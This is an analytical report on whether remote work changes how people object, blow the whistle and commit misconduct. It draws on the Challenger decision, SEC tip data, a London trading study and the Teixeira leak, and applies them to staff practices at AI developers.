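Distance from the decision-makers did not stop the engineers from objecting. Boisjoly and Thompson objected over the telephone and again in person, and they were overruled in the face-to-face discussion. McDonald objected in the same room as Mulloy and Reinartz, also without success.

Distance hid the disagreement more than it prevented it. Just before the break, McDonald asked Kilminster on the call to consider Hardy's point that the second ring would be in position to seal if gas got past the first. Hardy and Mulloy both took this as support for launching. Mulloy then heard McDonald argue in person against launching for half an hour, but Hardy, in Alabama, heard only the remark that seemed to favour it. An earlier call that day had also left people at different sites with different impressions. Lovingood, in Alabama, thought Thiokol was recommending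 a delay, while Reinartz, in Florida, thought it was only raising questions.

People can misunderstand each other just as badly in one room, however, as happened with another warning on the morning of the launch. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, worried that ice from the launch pad might strike it. Rocco Petrone, a senior Rockwell executive in California, telephoned two of his vice-presidents at Kennedy and told them to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell did not think it was safe to launch. At the nine o'clock meeting they said that Rockwell could not *assure* that it was safe. Aldrich, who was running the meeting, took this as a reservation and went ahead. The Commission agreed with him that the advice was ambiguous but thought NASA should have taken it more seriously, even though the ice did not cause the accident.

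Bringing all 34 people to Florida might have helped, because Hardy could have seen Boisjoly's face or spoken to Thompson in a corridor. But Thiokol's managers would presumably still have conferred in a separate room and reached the same answer. A video link would have been no better than the telephone during the break, because Thiokol could have turned off its camera as well as its microphone. It would have been simpler for Reinartz to ask each engineer by name for a recommendation, which he could have done by telephone. An AI developer that reviews a model's release by video could require this, and let staff send their answers directly to whoever makes the final decision.

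A single launch cannot show how often people miss an objection because they are at different sites. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015) links the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 to a similar pattern of decisions. This is a reason to give more weight to the history of accepted risk than to the telephone conference.

### Willingness to speak at a distance

More recent studies have directly tested whether people speak up less when they are apart, with conflicting results. *Is It Safe To Learn And Share?* (Verwijs and Acun-Roos, 2025) surveyed 143 members of communities of practice in agile software development, groups in which practitioners meet to learn from one another. Psychological safety, the belief that one can admit a mistake or disagree without suffering for it, was significantly lower online than face to face, and people who felt less safe were less inclined to keep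 contributing. The main threats members described were hostility and exclusion, often between rival camps. Colleagues who work together every day may treat each other better online than members of a loose community do, but they also have to worry about how their boss will react.

Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Remote Board Meetings and Board Monitoring Effectiveness*, found the reverse among directors of Chinese companies, who were more likely to dissent on proposals about monitoring management when the board met remotely in real time than when it met in person. Remote meetings particularly eased the pressure to conform on young directors in their first term and on those with social ties. This is the best evidence here because it is based on actual dissent, not on how safe people say they feel. It is still a correlation, and boards may meet remotely when there is more to disagree about.

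A third result comes from *Employee voice behavior and perceived control* (O'Brien, Ravichandran and Brodke, 2023), which surveyed staff of a local government in the Great Lakes region of the United States and found that moving from the office to remote work did not affect how much they spoke up. The survey covered only one employer and relied on staff's reports of their own behaviour.

The speaker's role probably explains some of the conflict. A director has a vote and is expected to dissent, so the main obstacle is the discomfort of opposing people at the same table. Remote meetings reduce that discomfort because the director can't see colleagues frown. An engineer with a half-formed doubt needs encouragement first and may look around the room for it, but in a remote meeting the engineer can't see colleagues nod. In *Job demands and resources perceived by hybrid working employees*, an interview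 study of German public administration, staff described a mental barrier to raising concerns in large online meetings because they felt watched and could not tell whether others approved.

*The hidden costs of hybrid working* suggests that distance also makes people less inclined to do anything beyond their own tasks. In the study, 112 hybrid workers in the United Kingdom kept a daily diary, and the researchers compared each person's remote days with their office days, which reduces selection bias. On remote days, people helped colleagues less, were less creative and identified less with their team, while their core work held steady. The diaries did not measure objections, but pointing out a flaw in another team's safety test is a similar kind of optional work.

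### Getting an objection to someone who can act

Someone willing to object still has to get a turn to speak. *Improving Meeting Inclusiveness using Speech Interruption Analysis* (Fu, Fan et al., 2023) describes a large survey at Microsoft in which the most common suggestion for making meetings more inclusive was to help remote participants interrupt. The software already had a virtual raise-hand button, but people used it in fewer than 1% of meetings.

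Cameras may not solve this problem. *Meeting effectiveness and inclusiveness* (2023) reports an earlier study of meetings that connected remote participants to a conference room. People in the room interrupted more, and remote participants found it no easier to interrupt by video than by audio alone. This is weak evidence against Vaughan's emphasis on missing visual cues. Faces convey much besides a wish to speak, and a later study found that meetings with more video were more inclusive. Thiokol's engineers also had no trouble getting a turn to speak in the first part of the call, because they were leading it.

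*Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025) describes an AI assistant that sends a meeting's host a chart of how long each person has spoken, because people who say little online tend to go unnoticed. Such a chart might have drawn attention to Ebeling, but it would not have picked out Boisjoly, who had already talked at length and whose silence mattered only at the end.

The host of an online meeting can also control what everyone else hears. Schwartz-Ziv (2026) describes Warner Music Group's online annual shareholder meeting in March 2026, which lasted seven and a half minutes. No shareholder spoke, and the host announced that there appeared to be no "germane" questions. A manager who screens written questions at a company-wide online meeting has the same power over what employees hear. At an in-person meeting, an employee can still speak out without being called on.

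An objection may have little influence even if everyone hears it. SIOP's *The Bridge*, a review by the professional body for workplace psychologists, treats feeling safe to speak and winning a manager's support as separate steps. Managers respond better to people they consider expert, credible and high in status, so location could matter if managers think less of staff they rarely see. According to the University of Michigan's *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025), remote employees used to be less visible and often missed meetings and informal news, but that bias has largely disappeared since the pandemic. The underlying study relied on interviews and observation in distributed organisations, so it is better evidence of how people now see remote colleagues than of whose warnings managers act on.

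The Chinese boards come closest to showing dissent and action together, because those that met remotely were also quicker to remove a chief executive for poor performance. But directors can dismiss the person they are criticising, whereas Boisjoly could only hope that his managers would pass on what he had told them. The only other option for staff in his position is to report directly to a regulator.

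## Whistleblowing in the United States after offices closed in 2020

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, received far more whistleblower tips after offices closed in 2020. It received 6,911 in the fiscal year that ended that September, 31% above the previous record, and 12,210 in fiscal 2021. Business Insider's *The Age of the Work-From-Home Whistleblower* put the total for 2022 at over 12,300 and argued that remote work had contributed to the increase. If so, an AI developer that moves its staff to remote work should expect more of them to take complaints outside the company.

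Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2010, in response to the financial crisis. A person whose information leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects. Tipsters can stay anonymous if they file through a lawyer. They can also be investors, competitors or anyone else who watches the market, so the totals include people who never worked for the company they accuse.

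### Two people, about 33,000 tips

The 2020 rise in whistleblower tips was a clear break from the earlier trend. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Program 2021 Annual Report to Congress* (2021), tips grew by about 10% a year from 2012 to 2018 and dipped slightly in 2019.

The later totals are misleading. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) reports that two individuals sent more than 14,000 of that year's tips and nearly 7,000 of the previous year's. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) attributes about 12,000 more to the same pair.

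| Fiscal year | All tips | From the two individuals | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5,282 | no figure | no figure |
| 2019 | 5,212 | no figure | no figure |
| 2020 | 6,911 | no figure | no figure |
| 2021 | 12,210 | no figure | no figure |
| 2022 | about 12,300 | no figure | no figure |
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | about 11,400 |
| 2024 | about 24,980 | over 14,000 | under 11,000 |
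| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |

The Los Angeles Times' *SEC payouts to whistleblowers plummet despite record surge in tips* (2023) reported a 50% increase in tips to the SEC in 2023. Excluding tips from two prolific senders, the 2023 total was lower than the full 2022 total. Those two, or others like them, may already have been active in 2021, when the number of tips nearly doubled.

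Even so, everyone else sent about 11,000 tips a year in 2023 and 2024, twice the number in 2019. The number rose again in 2025, when employers such as Meta had been requiring office days for two years. This makes it less likely that working from home was the main cause.

### What the new tips were about

Much of the increase in 2021 was in tips about market manipulation, which investors can report without inside knowledge of the company. The SEC received 3,090 of these tips that year and no more than 942 in any of the three years before. This increase accounts for at least 40% of the total rise.

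Tips about companies' own disclosures and finances rose much less, to 1,913 from a previous high of 1,710. These are the complaints where an employee, such as an accountant who has seen the real figures, would have the most to offer. The categories are rough because tipsters choose their own and because 2,185 tips in 2021 fitted none of those listed.

The total number of tips hardly changed in 2022, but many more of them were about cryptocurrency. Arnold & Porter's *Top Five Takeaways From SEC's Annual Whistleblower* (2022), a law firm's summary, notes that cryptocurrency complaints reached 14% of the total. That is about 1,700 tips, up from 762 the year before. Tips about everything else therefore fell by roughly 850 while many people were still working from home.

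Reports by employees may still have risen. The SEC publishes the share of insiders only among award winners, about 60% in 2021, and they are a tiny and unusual fraction of the people who submit tips.

### Why people at home might report more

Employees can gather evidence more easily at home. In Arizent's *Whistleblowing soars to record with Americans working from home*, originally a Bloomberg article, the lawyer Jordan Thomas pointed out that nobody sees remote staff photocopying documents and that they can record a meeting from the dining table. Thomas helped set up the SEC's whistleblower programme and now represents tipsters. Adam Waytz, a psychologist who has studied whistleblowers' motives, said in the same article that people who feel disconnected from work are more comfortable speaking up.

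Mary Inman, who has represented whistleblowers for 25 years, told Business Insider that remote staff had not developed the same loyalty to their employers and that the risks seemed further away. Thomas and Inman both earn their living from whistleblowers. They meet the people who decided to come forward, so they can't tell how many others noticed something at home and did nothing.

In *Speaking up from home*, Vandekerckhove, a professor of business ethics, says that whistleblower reports typically peaked after public holidays and long weekends even before the pandemic. He argues that time at home lets people reflect and find their courage. The same people had the same jobs before and after the weekend, so differences between remote and office staff can't explain the pattern. But he gives no figures, and a long weekend may just delay reports that people would have made on the Friday.

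He also expects remote work to change what people report. Staff who would once have grumbled over lunch may complain formally instead, so a company could receive more reports without more wrongdoing. Others may feel so detached from the office that they no longer care what happens there.

These influences are hard to separate in individual cases. Joohn Choe, a contractor who researched extremism for Facebook from home, concluded that the company was letting people under US sanctions keep their accounts. He first raised this internally, then complained to the Treasury and Justice departments when he grew tired of waiting. He told Business Insider that working without anyone looking over his shoulder made it easier to question what he was doing. But he had worked remotely before, and he might not have gone outside the company if Facebook had answered him promptly.

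Being present can also give a whistleblower evidence. In 2017, Simon Edelman, a photographer at the US Department of Energy, leaked pictures he had taken in the room as the energy secretary hugged a coal executive who had brought him a policy plan.

### Awards, layoffs and the pandemic

SEC officials attributed much of the increase in tips to financial awards. Stephanie Avakian, then the agency's head of enforcement, said in December 2020 that larger awards were encouraging people to come forward, and that it was too soon to judge the quality of the new tips. In October, the agency had announced a $114 million award to one person, its largest at the time. It awarded about $564 million in fiscal 2021, slightly more than in all its previous years combined.

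The timing of the $114 million award fits the second jump in tips better than the first. Officials told Arizent's reporters that the surge took hold in March 2020, seven months before the award, but the far bigger rise of fiscal 2021 was just beginning when the award came. Later years are harder to interpret, because total awards fell to about $60 million in 2025 while tips from everyone except the two prolific senders reached about 15,000. Awards remain a serious explanation, since people may remember news of a $114 million award long after payments shrink.

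Layoffs could produce the same pattern as remote work, because people who have lost their jobs are also at home and out of their manager's sight, and they no longer fear dismissal. There is little evidence that this mattered. LRN, a company that sells ethics training, cites a Wall Street Journal report that furloughed and laid-off staff were more likely to report misconduct, but LRN gives no numbers.

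The pandemic also gave people new things to report. The SEC received allegations that companies had misled investors about how badly the virus was hurting business. Complaints to the whistleblower programme at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety, rose by 30% between February and May 2020. Many of the people with the most to report about unsafe workplaces were still working on site. One of them, Dawn Wooten, a nurse at a detention centre in Georgia, alleged that the centre was failing to report Covid cases and was shredding medical documents.

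Offices closed, people lost their jobs and new kinds of wrongdoing appeared within the same few weeks, so the timing of the surge in whistleblowing can't show which of them caused it.

### Did fewer insiders tell their employer first?

In *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect In Internal Reporting*, written for the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, Mazzella and Schulman say that in recent years more than 80% of successful insider whistleblowers had raised their concerns internally before going to the SEC, but that the share dropped to 75% in fiscal 2021. They suggest that remote work left staff unsure how to raise a problem and less comfortable doing so.

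The drop amounts to about three people. Some 65 insiders received awards that year, and roughly 16 of them had gone straight to the SEC. If 80% had reported internally first, that number would have been 13. In a group this small, the share could easily move five points by chance.

The SEC's wording is also looser than the claim. The SEC wrote "more than 75%", so 16 is an upper limit, and that percentage includes insiders who reported nothing internally but understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew.

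The delay between a tip and an award is a bigger problem. Before anyone is paid, the SEC has to investigate, win penalties of more than $1 million and publish a notice of the case. The tipster then has 90 days to apply, and officials review the application before it goes to the commissioners. The agency warns that the process can take several years, but fiscal 2021 ended only 18 months after offices closed. The Arizent article likewise ties awards paid in the first months of the pandemic to investigations that almost certainly began before the pandemic did.

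Most of those 65 people therefore probably sent their tips while they still worked in an office. If they really were less inclined to tell their employers first, the cause probably predates the pandemic. One possible cause is a February 2018 Supreme Court decision, which held that the law behind the SEC programme protects employees from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, so those who told only their manager lost that protection.

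Data on later awards could have settled the matter, but the SEC stopped publishing the share of whistleblowers who had first reported internally. Platt (2023), in *Going Dark(er)*, found that the agency's report for 2022 omitted this figure, which it had included every year since 2014. He could find no good confidentiality reason for the omission. The SEC has since resumed publishing the share who were insiders, which was 62% in 2024, but not how many of those insiders had first gone to their employer.

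### Fewer internal reports, then more

Reporting inside companies fell at first. The median client of NAVEX, which sells software for handling complaints, received about 1.4 reports per 100 employees in 2019 through hotlines, web forms and other channels. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) gives a median of 1.30 for 2020, 1.26 for 2021, 1.47 for 2022 and a record 1.65 for 2025.

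Remote staff going to the SEC instead of their employers could explain only a small part of the fall in internal reports in 2020. NAVEX's clients received about 1.3 million reports that year, so a 7% fall is roughly 100,000 reports, while tips to the SEC rose by about 1,700. Most of the missing reports either concerned matters outside the SEC's remit or were never made to anyone.

The *2021 Risk & Compliance Incident Management Benchmark Report* (Penman and Burt, 2021) tracked the decline in whistleblowing reports by month. Reports rose in March 2020 as the first shutdowns began, then dropped by more than 30% to a low in May. Health and safety complaints rose from 10% of all reports at the start of the year to 21% in March. NAVEX Global (2021) attributed the overall decline to both unemployment and the move to remote work, but its data can't separate their effects.

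There is better evidence that people lost informal ways to raise a concern. Some of NAVEX's clients count only hotline and web reports, while others also log emails and conversations with managers. In 2020 the median level of reporting rose in the first group, and the gap between the groups narrowed. Penman and Burt infer that some people who would once have used another channel filled in a web form instead, and that others did not report at all. An AI developer that closed its offices and watched only its hotline could therefore have thought that staff were speaking up more when they were raising fewer concerns overall.

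The typical delay before someone reported an accounting problem also grew, from 16 days to 36. Penman and Burt suggest that remote work may have made such problems harder to see, but also that changes in the law may have led people to go to regulators first. If staff at an AI developer took 20 days longer to report a falsified safety test, the model might be on sale before they reported it.

The recovery came while hybrid work was still common, so remote work can't have permanently reduced internal reporting. NAVEX (2022) suggests the job market was one reason for the change. The share of anonymous reports fell from 56% in 2020 to 50% in 2021, and the company thinks people who could easily find another job were less afraid to give their names. The whole series is weak evidence about the effects of remote work, however. Retailers and health-care providers top the list of industries in NAVEX's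 database, and most of their staff have to work on site. The number of client organisations also grew from 3,027 in the 2020 data to 4,052 in the 2025 data, so the medians describe a changing group.

### Opinions, and a study that comes close

The law firm Freshfields (2023) found that 85% of those it surveyed thought remote and hybrid work had had a long-term effect on whistleblowing, though they disagreed about the direction and the reasons. Among people aged 25 to 34, 32% thought the privacy of remote work made reporting more comfortable, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over. In the United States, 41% thought staff who felt less connected were more likely to report externally or on social media, about twice the share in Britain or France.

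These answers are opinions about what other people do. Freshfields broke them down by age, country and industry, but not by whether respondents themselves worked remotely. No published survey appears to compare how often remote and on-site staff report wrongdoing, or whether they report it inside or outside the company. The survey of local-government staff in the Great Lakes region found that remote work made no difference to speaking up, but it covered voicing ideas and concerns in general.

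The closest thing to a test of the effect of location is *Fraud at a Distance?* (Barrios, Guo and Zhu, 2025), which examines misconduct rather than whistleblowing. The study compared American companies by how feasible it was for their staff to work from home. After 2020, signs of financial misreporting fell sharply at the companies where remote work was most feasible, and the fall was larger where work depended heavily on teams. The economists conclude that financial misconduct is often a group activity that relies on people meeting and trusting each other.

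If that is right, extra wrongdoing at those companies can't explain a rise in tips about them. Either people became more willing to report, or the extra tips were about other companies. Barrios and colleagues did not count tips, and no study appears to have isolated the effect of location on whistleblowing. The SEC could try to do so by comparing tips about the two kinds of company before and after March 2020. It would first have to separate employees from investors in its records and exclude the two people who wrote to it thousands of times.

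## London traders: rule-breaking at home and in the office

Unlike whistleblower statistics, an investment bank's records of suspicious trades don't depend on people deciding to report, because surveillance software flags the trades. Cumming, Firth and colleagues (2023), in *Work-from-home and the risk of securities misconduct*, obtained these records for 162 traders at one London bank from January 2019 to March 2021. After the pandemic began, traders who worked entirely from home triggered fewer warnings than before, while those who still came to the office triggered more.

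### Who went home

Before March 2020, nobody at the bank traded outside the office. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial firms, then issued emergency rules that allowed trading from home, and distancing rules left too little room in the building for everyone. Each trading desk decided who would stay, keeping some critical roles in the office and making allowances for personal circumstances, such as children at home. The bank told the researchers that the risk of misconduct played no part in these decisions.

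Cumming and colleagues used building-pass records to find out where people worked. The home group was the 86 traders who spent at least 98% of their working days at home from 19 March 2020, and the office group was the other 76. The study's averages imply that the office group also worked from home on more than 40% of lockdown days, so the study compares fully remote work with hybrid work.

### What an alert means

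The bank's software checks trades and messages against the rules of exchanges, regulators and the bank itself. Staff review each possible breach twice. The study counts a case as an alert only if it remained after both reviews and was serious enough for the surveillance team to ask the trader's department for an explanation.

Trading alerts cover practices such as wash trades, in which someone in effect trades with themselves to make a market look busier than it is. Communication alerts come from phone calls, emails and online chats, and cover behaviour such as using deceptive language and sharing secrets.

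An alert does not prove misconduct, because the trader may have a good explanation or have made an honest mistake. Investigations can take years, and the researchers did not have the final verdicts, so they assumed that alerts rise and fall with serious misconduct. The bank kept the same rules, software and review process throughout, which makes the assumption more plausible. But the software may miss more misconduct at home, where a trader can tip off a friend on a personal phone with no colleague in earshot. Trades must go through the bank's systems wherever the trader works, so the trading alerts are probably the better guide.

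### From a daily rate to a yearly chance

The traders had 138 alerts in 88,441 working days. To make such small rates easier to grasp, the researchers converted them into the chance that a trader has at least one alert in a year of 220 working days.

Before lockdown, the office group had 49 alerts in 23,408 working days, a daily rate *p* of 0.002093. The chance of getting through one day without an alert is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through 220 days in a row is (1 − *p*)^220. The chance of at least one alert is whatever remains:

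1 − (1 − 0.002093)^220 = 1 − 0.631 = 36.9%

The same calculation for each group and period gives:

| Group and period | Alerts | Working days | Daily rate | Yearly chance of an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office group, before lockdown | 49 | 23,408 | 0.002093 | 36.9% |
| Office group, during lockdown | 51 | 18,238 | 0.002796 | 46.0% |
| Home group, before lockdown | 25 | 26,488 | 0.000944 | 18.8% |
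| Home group, during lockdown | 13 | 20,307 | 0.000640 | 13.1% |

Before rounding, the home group's chance fell by 5.6 percentage points and the office group's rose by 9.1. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore:

−5.6 − 9.1 = −14.7 percentage points

This fall is relative, meaning that the home group's chance of an alert ended up 14.7 points lower than if it had risen as much as the office group's. Most of the effect comes from the increase among office traders, not from any improvement at home.

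One trader accounts for much of that increase. The office group had 51 alerts during lockdown, nine of them for that trader, compared with about 38 at its old daily rate. The formula also treats every trader in a group as equally likely to have an alert, which overstates how many people were involved. Only 26 of the 76 office traders (34%) had any alert during lockdown, even though that period was slightly longer than the 220 days used to calculate the 46.0% figure.

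### "Five times less likely"

A Fortune commentary by Tsipursky (2023), *New research suggests bankers are 5 times less likely to engage in financial misconduct*, brought the study to a wider audience. The fivefold difference in the title matches the yearly chance of a trading alert during lockdown, which was 37.6% in the office group and 7.3% in the home group.

Those percentages leave out communication alerts, and they include a gap that existed before anyone went home. When all 162 people worked in the office, the chance of a trading alert was already 32.0% for those who would later stay there and 16.0% for those who would later work from home, so working from home cannot explain the whole fivefold difference. A company that used that difference to predict the effect of sending everyone home would expect far too large a drop in trading alerts.

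### How fragile the result is

In the simplest test, the effect for all alerts was not statistically significant. The t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by a measure of its uncertainty, was −1.36, and researchers usually look for a value above about 2 or below about −2. If location made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this large about one time in six.

Cumming and colleagues prefer models that count each trader's alerts in each period, because they suit rare events better. In these models, the home group had about half as many alerts as it would have if it had followed the office group's trend. The result was significant at the 10% level for all alerts and at the 5% level for trading alerts alone. Preferring these models is reasonable, but the finding needs more support because it depends on the choice of model.

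The alert counts are small. The home group's trading alerts fell from 21 before lockdown to 7 during it, about nine fewer than the roughly 16 expected at its earlier rate. Communication alerts rose by 50% in both groups, from 8 to 12 in the office and from 4 to 6 at home, so the count models estimate that working from home had no effect on them. With so few alerts, however, the models could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction.

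The researchers checked for parallel trends by dividing the period before lockdown into four 110-day blocks. The two groups appeared to move together, but the home group averaged only about six alerts per block, so the check could have missed quite a large difference.

A more serious worry is that the bank decided desk by desk who would work from home, and the pandemic may have disrupted some desks' markets more than others. If the desks that kept more people in the office also traded in more volatile markets, their traders might have made more mistakes wherever they worked. The researchers adjusted for daily movements in the FTSE 100, an index of large UK companies' shares, but a market-wide index can't capture volatility in the particular products that one desk trades.

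People at home might also have traded less. The researchers could not rule this out, but they note that traders' targets and incentives did not change and that the bank's own review did not identify lower trading volume as a cause. They also cite the lack of a difference in communication alerts as a sign that work continued normally, but this argument is weak because the home group had only ten such alerts in more than two years.

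The data are confidential and remain with the bank, so nobody else can rerun the analysis. They also end in March 2021, and Cumming and colleagues acknowledge that traders may have returned to old habits once the novelty of home working wore off.

### Tips and bad examples

If the effect is real, one possible reason is that traders at home hear fewer secrets. Insider trading requires information that the public lacks, and people who share coffee breaks have more chances to pass it on. Another possible reason is contagion, in which people see colleagues break a rule and come to regard it as normal.

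*Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) provides good evidence that fraud spreads among colleagues at American financial advisory firms. It examines 483 mergers between such firms from 1999 to 2011. A merger might combine two firms' branches in both Boston and Chicago, but give only the Boston advisers new colleagues with a record of fraud. Researchers can then compare those advisers with the Chicago advisers from the same original firm, who went through the same merger. This largely answers the objection that dishonest people choose to work together.

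Advisers whose new colleagues had an above-average rate of past fraud were 38% more likely to commit fraud in the next three years, though only 1.8% of all advisers in the merged firms did so. The effect was stronger between people of similar age or the same ethnicity, and it remained when the researchers excluded supervisors. Two members of the team, Dimmock and Gerken (2018), estimate in a later summary, *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases through co-workers. They conclude that bad behaviour seems easier to learn from colleagues than good behaviour. The findings from the online retailer were more encouraging, since engineers who had sat together wrote better code.

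The merger study supports the idea that misconduct can spread in offices, but everyone in it worked at a branch, so it can't show whether bad habits also spread through calls and chat messages. Contagion also doesn't easily explain why the London office group's alerts became more frequent after March 2020, when its traders spent less time in the building and had fewer colleagues around. If sharing an office were the main cause of misconduct, the group's alerts should have fallen too, but by less than the home group's. Something else about the pandemic, such as volatile markets, must have increased them, and it is hard to be sure that it would have had an equal effect on the desks that went home.

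### What supervisors add

Regulators have long worried about the opposite problem. The SEC's *Staff Legal Bulletin No. 17* warns that some brokerage firms have small, scattered offices with no supervisor on site, which can make it easier to break the law and hide it. It draws on enforcement cases in which supervision had failed. These show that the danger exists, but not how often staff in such offices break rules compared with staff at headquarters.

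Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Supervisor Informal Authority and Employee Financial Misconduct*, found that differences between individual branch supervisors explained at least as much of the variation in misconduct as differences between firms did, and more than twice as much in the main analysis. Supervisors had the most influence in firms with distant branches, probably because headquarters has to leave more decisions to them. They affect misconduct partly through whom they hire and how closely they watch people with a bad record.

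This is compatible with contagion, because a supervisor who hires someone with a history of fraud also sets a bad example for the rest of the branch. It also doesn't imply that supervisors have to sit near their staff, since a manager can turn down a risky applicant or check a past offender's trades from anywhere. But distance makes it harder to notice things that no system records, such as two traders falling silent when the manager walks past.

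### Can monitoring replace presence?

The London bank kept its checks in place when its traders went home, and that may be why their behaviour did not get worse. Strategic Finance's *Remote Work and Budgetary Reporting* describes an experiment that varied both location and checking. The researchers gave 282 business students the roles of owner, manager and employee. Employees requested money for a project. Only they knew its exact cost, and they could pad the request to earn more. Some worked in a campus computer room and others joined by video from home. In about half the campus sessions and half the remote ones, the manager could reject a request.

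The researchers scored honesty from 0% for requesting the maximum to 100% for requesting the true cost. If a project cost $3,000 and the maximum was $4,000, an employee who requested $3,500 would score 50%.

| | Manager could reject | Manager could not reject |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 72.2% | 48.9% |
| On campus | 61.2% | 52.2% |

The manager's power to refuse raised honesty by 23.3 points at home and by 9.0 points on campus, though the campus increase was not statistically significant. Without that power, remote students were slightly less honest than those on campus. The researchers think working remotely made people consider the owner's interests more, but only when the prospect of a review made them stop and think. Their explanation is debatable, and students playing for small sums may behave differently from traders. Still, the pattern suggests companies should be more reluctant to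 remove a check on remote staff than on office staff.

Similarly, Barrios and colleagues found less financial misreporting at American firms where staff could work remotely. The declines were larger at firms with effective internal controls. They were also larger where employees had thought poorly of the culture and leadership before the pandemic, as one would expect if people had been learning bad habits in the office. The study supports the London result but does not replicate it, because it compares the accounts of whole companies rather than the conduct of individuals at home and in the office.

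However, surveillance may make appeals to an employer's values less effective. Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, argue that remote workers are more likely to misbehave because they feel less attached to their employer and their employer sees less of what they do. They tested remedies on nearly 4,000 people doing short online jobs. According to Columbia Business School's *Remote Work Improves When Companies Share Their Values*, messages about the employer's values and warnings that the work was monitored each reduced misconduct. But the messages stopped helping when workers also received the warning, perhaps because it made them feel distrusted. All the participants worked remotely, so the experiment can't show whether location matters, and people hired for one small task have little loyalty for monitoring to weaken. Such a loss would matter more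 at AI developers, which rely partly on staff caring about safety for its own sake.

### Traders and AI researchers

The bank monitored its traders as closely at home as in the office, so the London findings are somewhat reassuring for a developer that logs code, files and messages equally thoroughly everywhere. They offer no reassurance to a developer whose remote staff run experiments on poorly supervised laptops, as Gladstone AI's informants described.

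A forbidden trade leaves a record, but a researcher can pass on an algorithmic insight from memory without leaving one. The theory about inside tips is more relevant to leaked insights than the alert figures are, because a person who overhears less has less to pass on.

Copying the bank's surveillance in full could also discourage engineers from raising safety concerns. Software that scans calls and chats for leaked secrets would pick up an engineer telling a colleague that a safety test looked rushed. Traders can do their jobs knowing that the bank monitors their work calls and messages, but an engineer who knows she is monitored might not mention her doubts.

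The worst losses are also too rare for a study like this to detect. Kowaleski and colleagues mention a trader whose unauthorised deals cost the French bank Société Générale $7.7 billion in 2008. A theft of model weights would be similar, in that one person's act would do more damage than hundreds of minor breaches. Cumming and colleagues argue that fewer alerts should mean a lower chance of such a disaster, but their data included no disasters, so they could not test this.

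## Jack Teixeira: a leak from a secure government workplace

Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the US Air National Guard, leaked hundreds of pages of classified documents in 2022 and 2023 from one of the most tightly controlled kinds of workplace. Several colleagues noticed him reading intelligence he had no reason to read, but he kept leaking for months afterwards. Leaks this large are too rare to appear in statistics like the London bank's, but this case directly tests whether people who share an office will catch a dangerous insider.

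### Clearances, need-to-know and secure rooms

The US government classifies information by how much its release could harm national security. Releasing Confidential information could cause damage, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information exceptionally grave damage. Intelligence that could expose a source or a method of collection may also count as Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which people need separate approval to see.

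Applicants for a clearance fill in a long questionnaire about their past homes, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. For Top Secret, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them. Officials then weigh the results against 13 published guidelines. The government used to repeat the investigation every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. It now uses continuous vetting, in which computers check criminal, financial and other records throughout a person's career. The Defense Department finished enrolling its clearance holders in 2021. These checks can detect an arrest or a bankruptcy, but not what someone reads at work.

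A security clearance does not entitle its holder to read everything classified at that level. Under a 1995 executive order, a cleared person may see information only if whoever holds it decides they need it for official work. This rule, known as need-to-know, is the government's version of compartmentalisation.

A directive in force since 2017 also requires clearance holders to report their own foreign travel, arrests, bankruptcies and similar events. They must also report colleagues who drink too much, come into unexplained money, misuse computer systems or refuse to follow security rules. The government therefore requires the mutual watchfulness that some people recommend to AI developers.

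Staff may normally read, discuss or store SCI only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building accredited for the purpose. It has controlled entrances, alarms and soundproofed walls, and people generally leave their phones outside. A SCIF protects well against burglars and eavesdroppers, but much less well against someone with a pass who carries out a document in a pocket.

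### Far more access than the job required

Teixeira enlisted in September 2019 and received a Top Secret clearance with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information in 2021. He worked for the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base in Massachusetts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, his main job was to maintain and repair other people's classified workstations.

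The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure*, a summary of its Inspector General's inquiry, lists the unit's tendency to confuse access to a classified system with need-to-know as one of the indirect causes of the leak. Someone who repairs computers may need access to a whole system without needing to read anything on it.

According to the Inspector General's full report, from August 2023, the unit's leaders encouraged support staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The briefings gave staff more secret detail than that purpose required. They also made it harder to judge whether a technician who was reading intelligence was doing anything wrong. An AI developer that invites every team to its research talks takes a similar risk for a similar reason.

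From early 2022, Teixeira used a secure workstation at the base to run hundreds of searches unrelated to his duties. He typed up some of what he found for acquaintances on Discord, a chat platform, and later posted photographs of documents. In the *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023), the U.S. Department of Justice wrote that the evidence pointed to him taking papers to his family home and photographing them there. He also encouraged his Discord acquaintances to request particular information.

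Teixeira had signed several agreements to protect classified material, some of which included warnings that disclosing it could be a crime. There had also been warning signs before he enlisted. In 2018 his high school suspended him after a classmate overheard him talking about guns, Molotov cocktails and racial threats. He said he had been referring to a video game. The local police then refused him a firearms permit because of the remarks. When he applied again in 2020, he cited his position of trust in the government as a reason to approve the permit.

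The background investigation therefore did not keep him out. The Air Force also blames a failure to share the results of clearance investigations, so his commanders may not have known about the suspension.

### What colleagues saw

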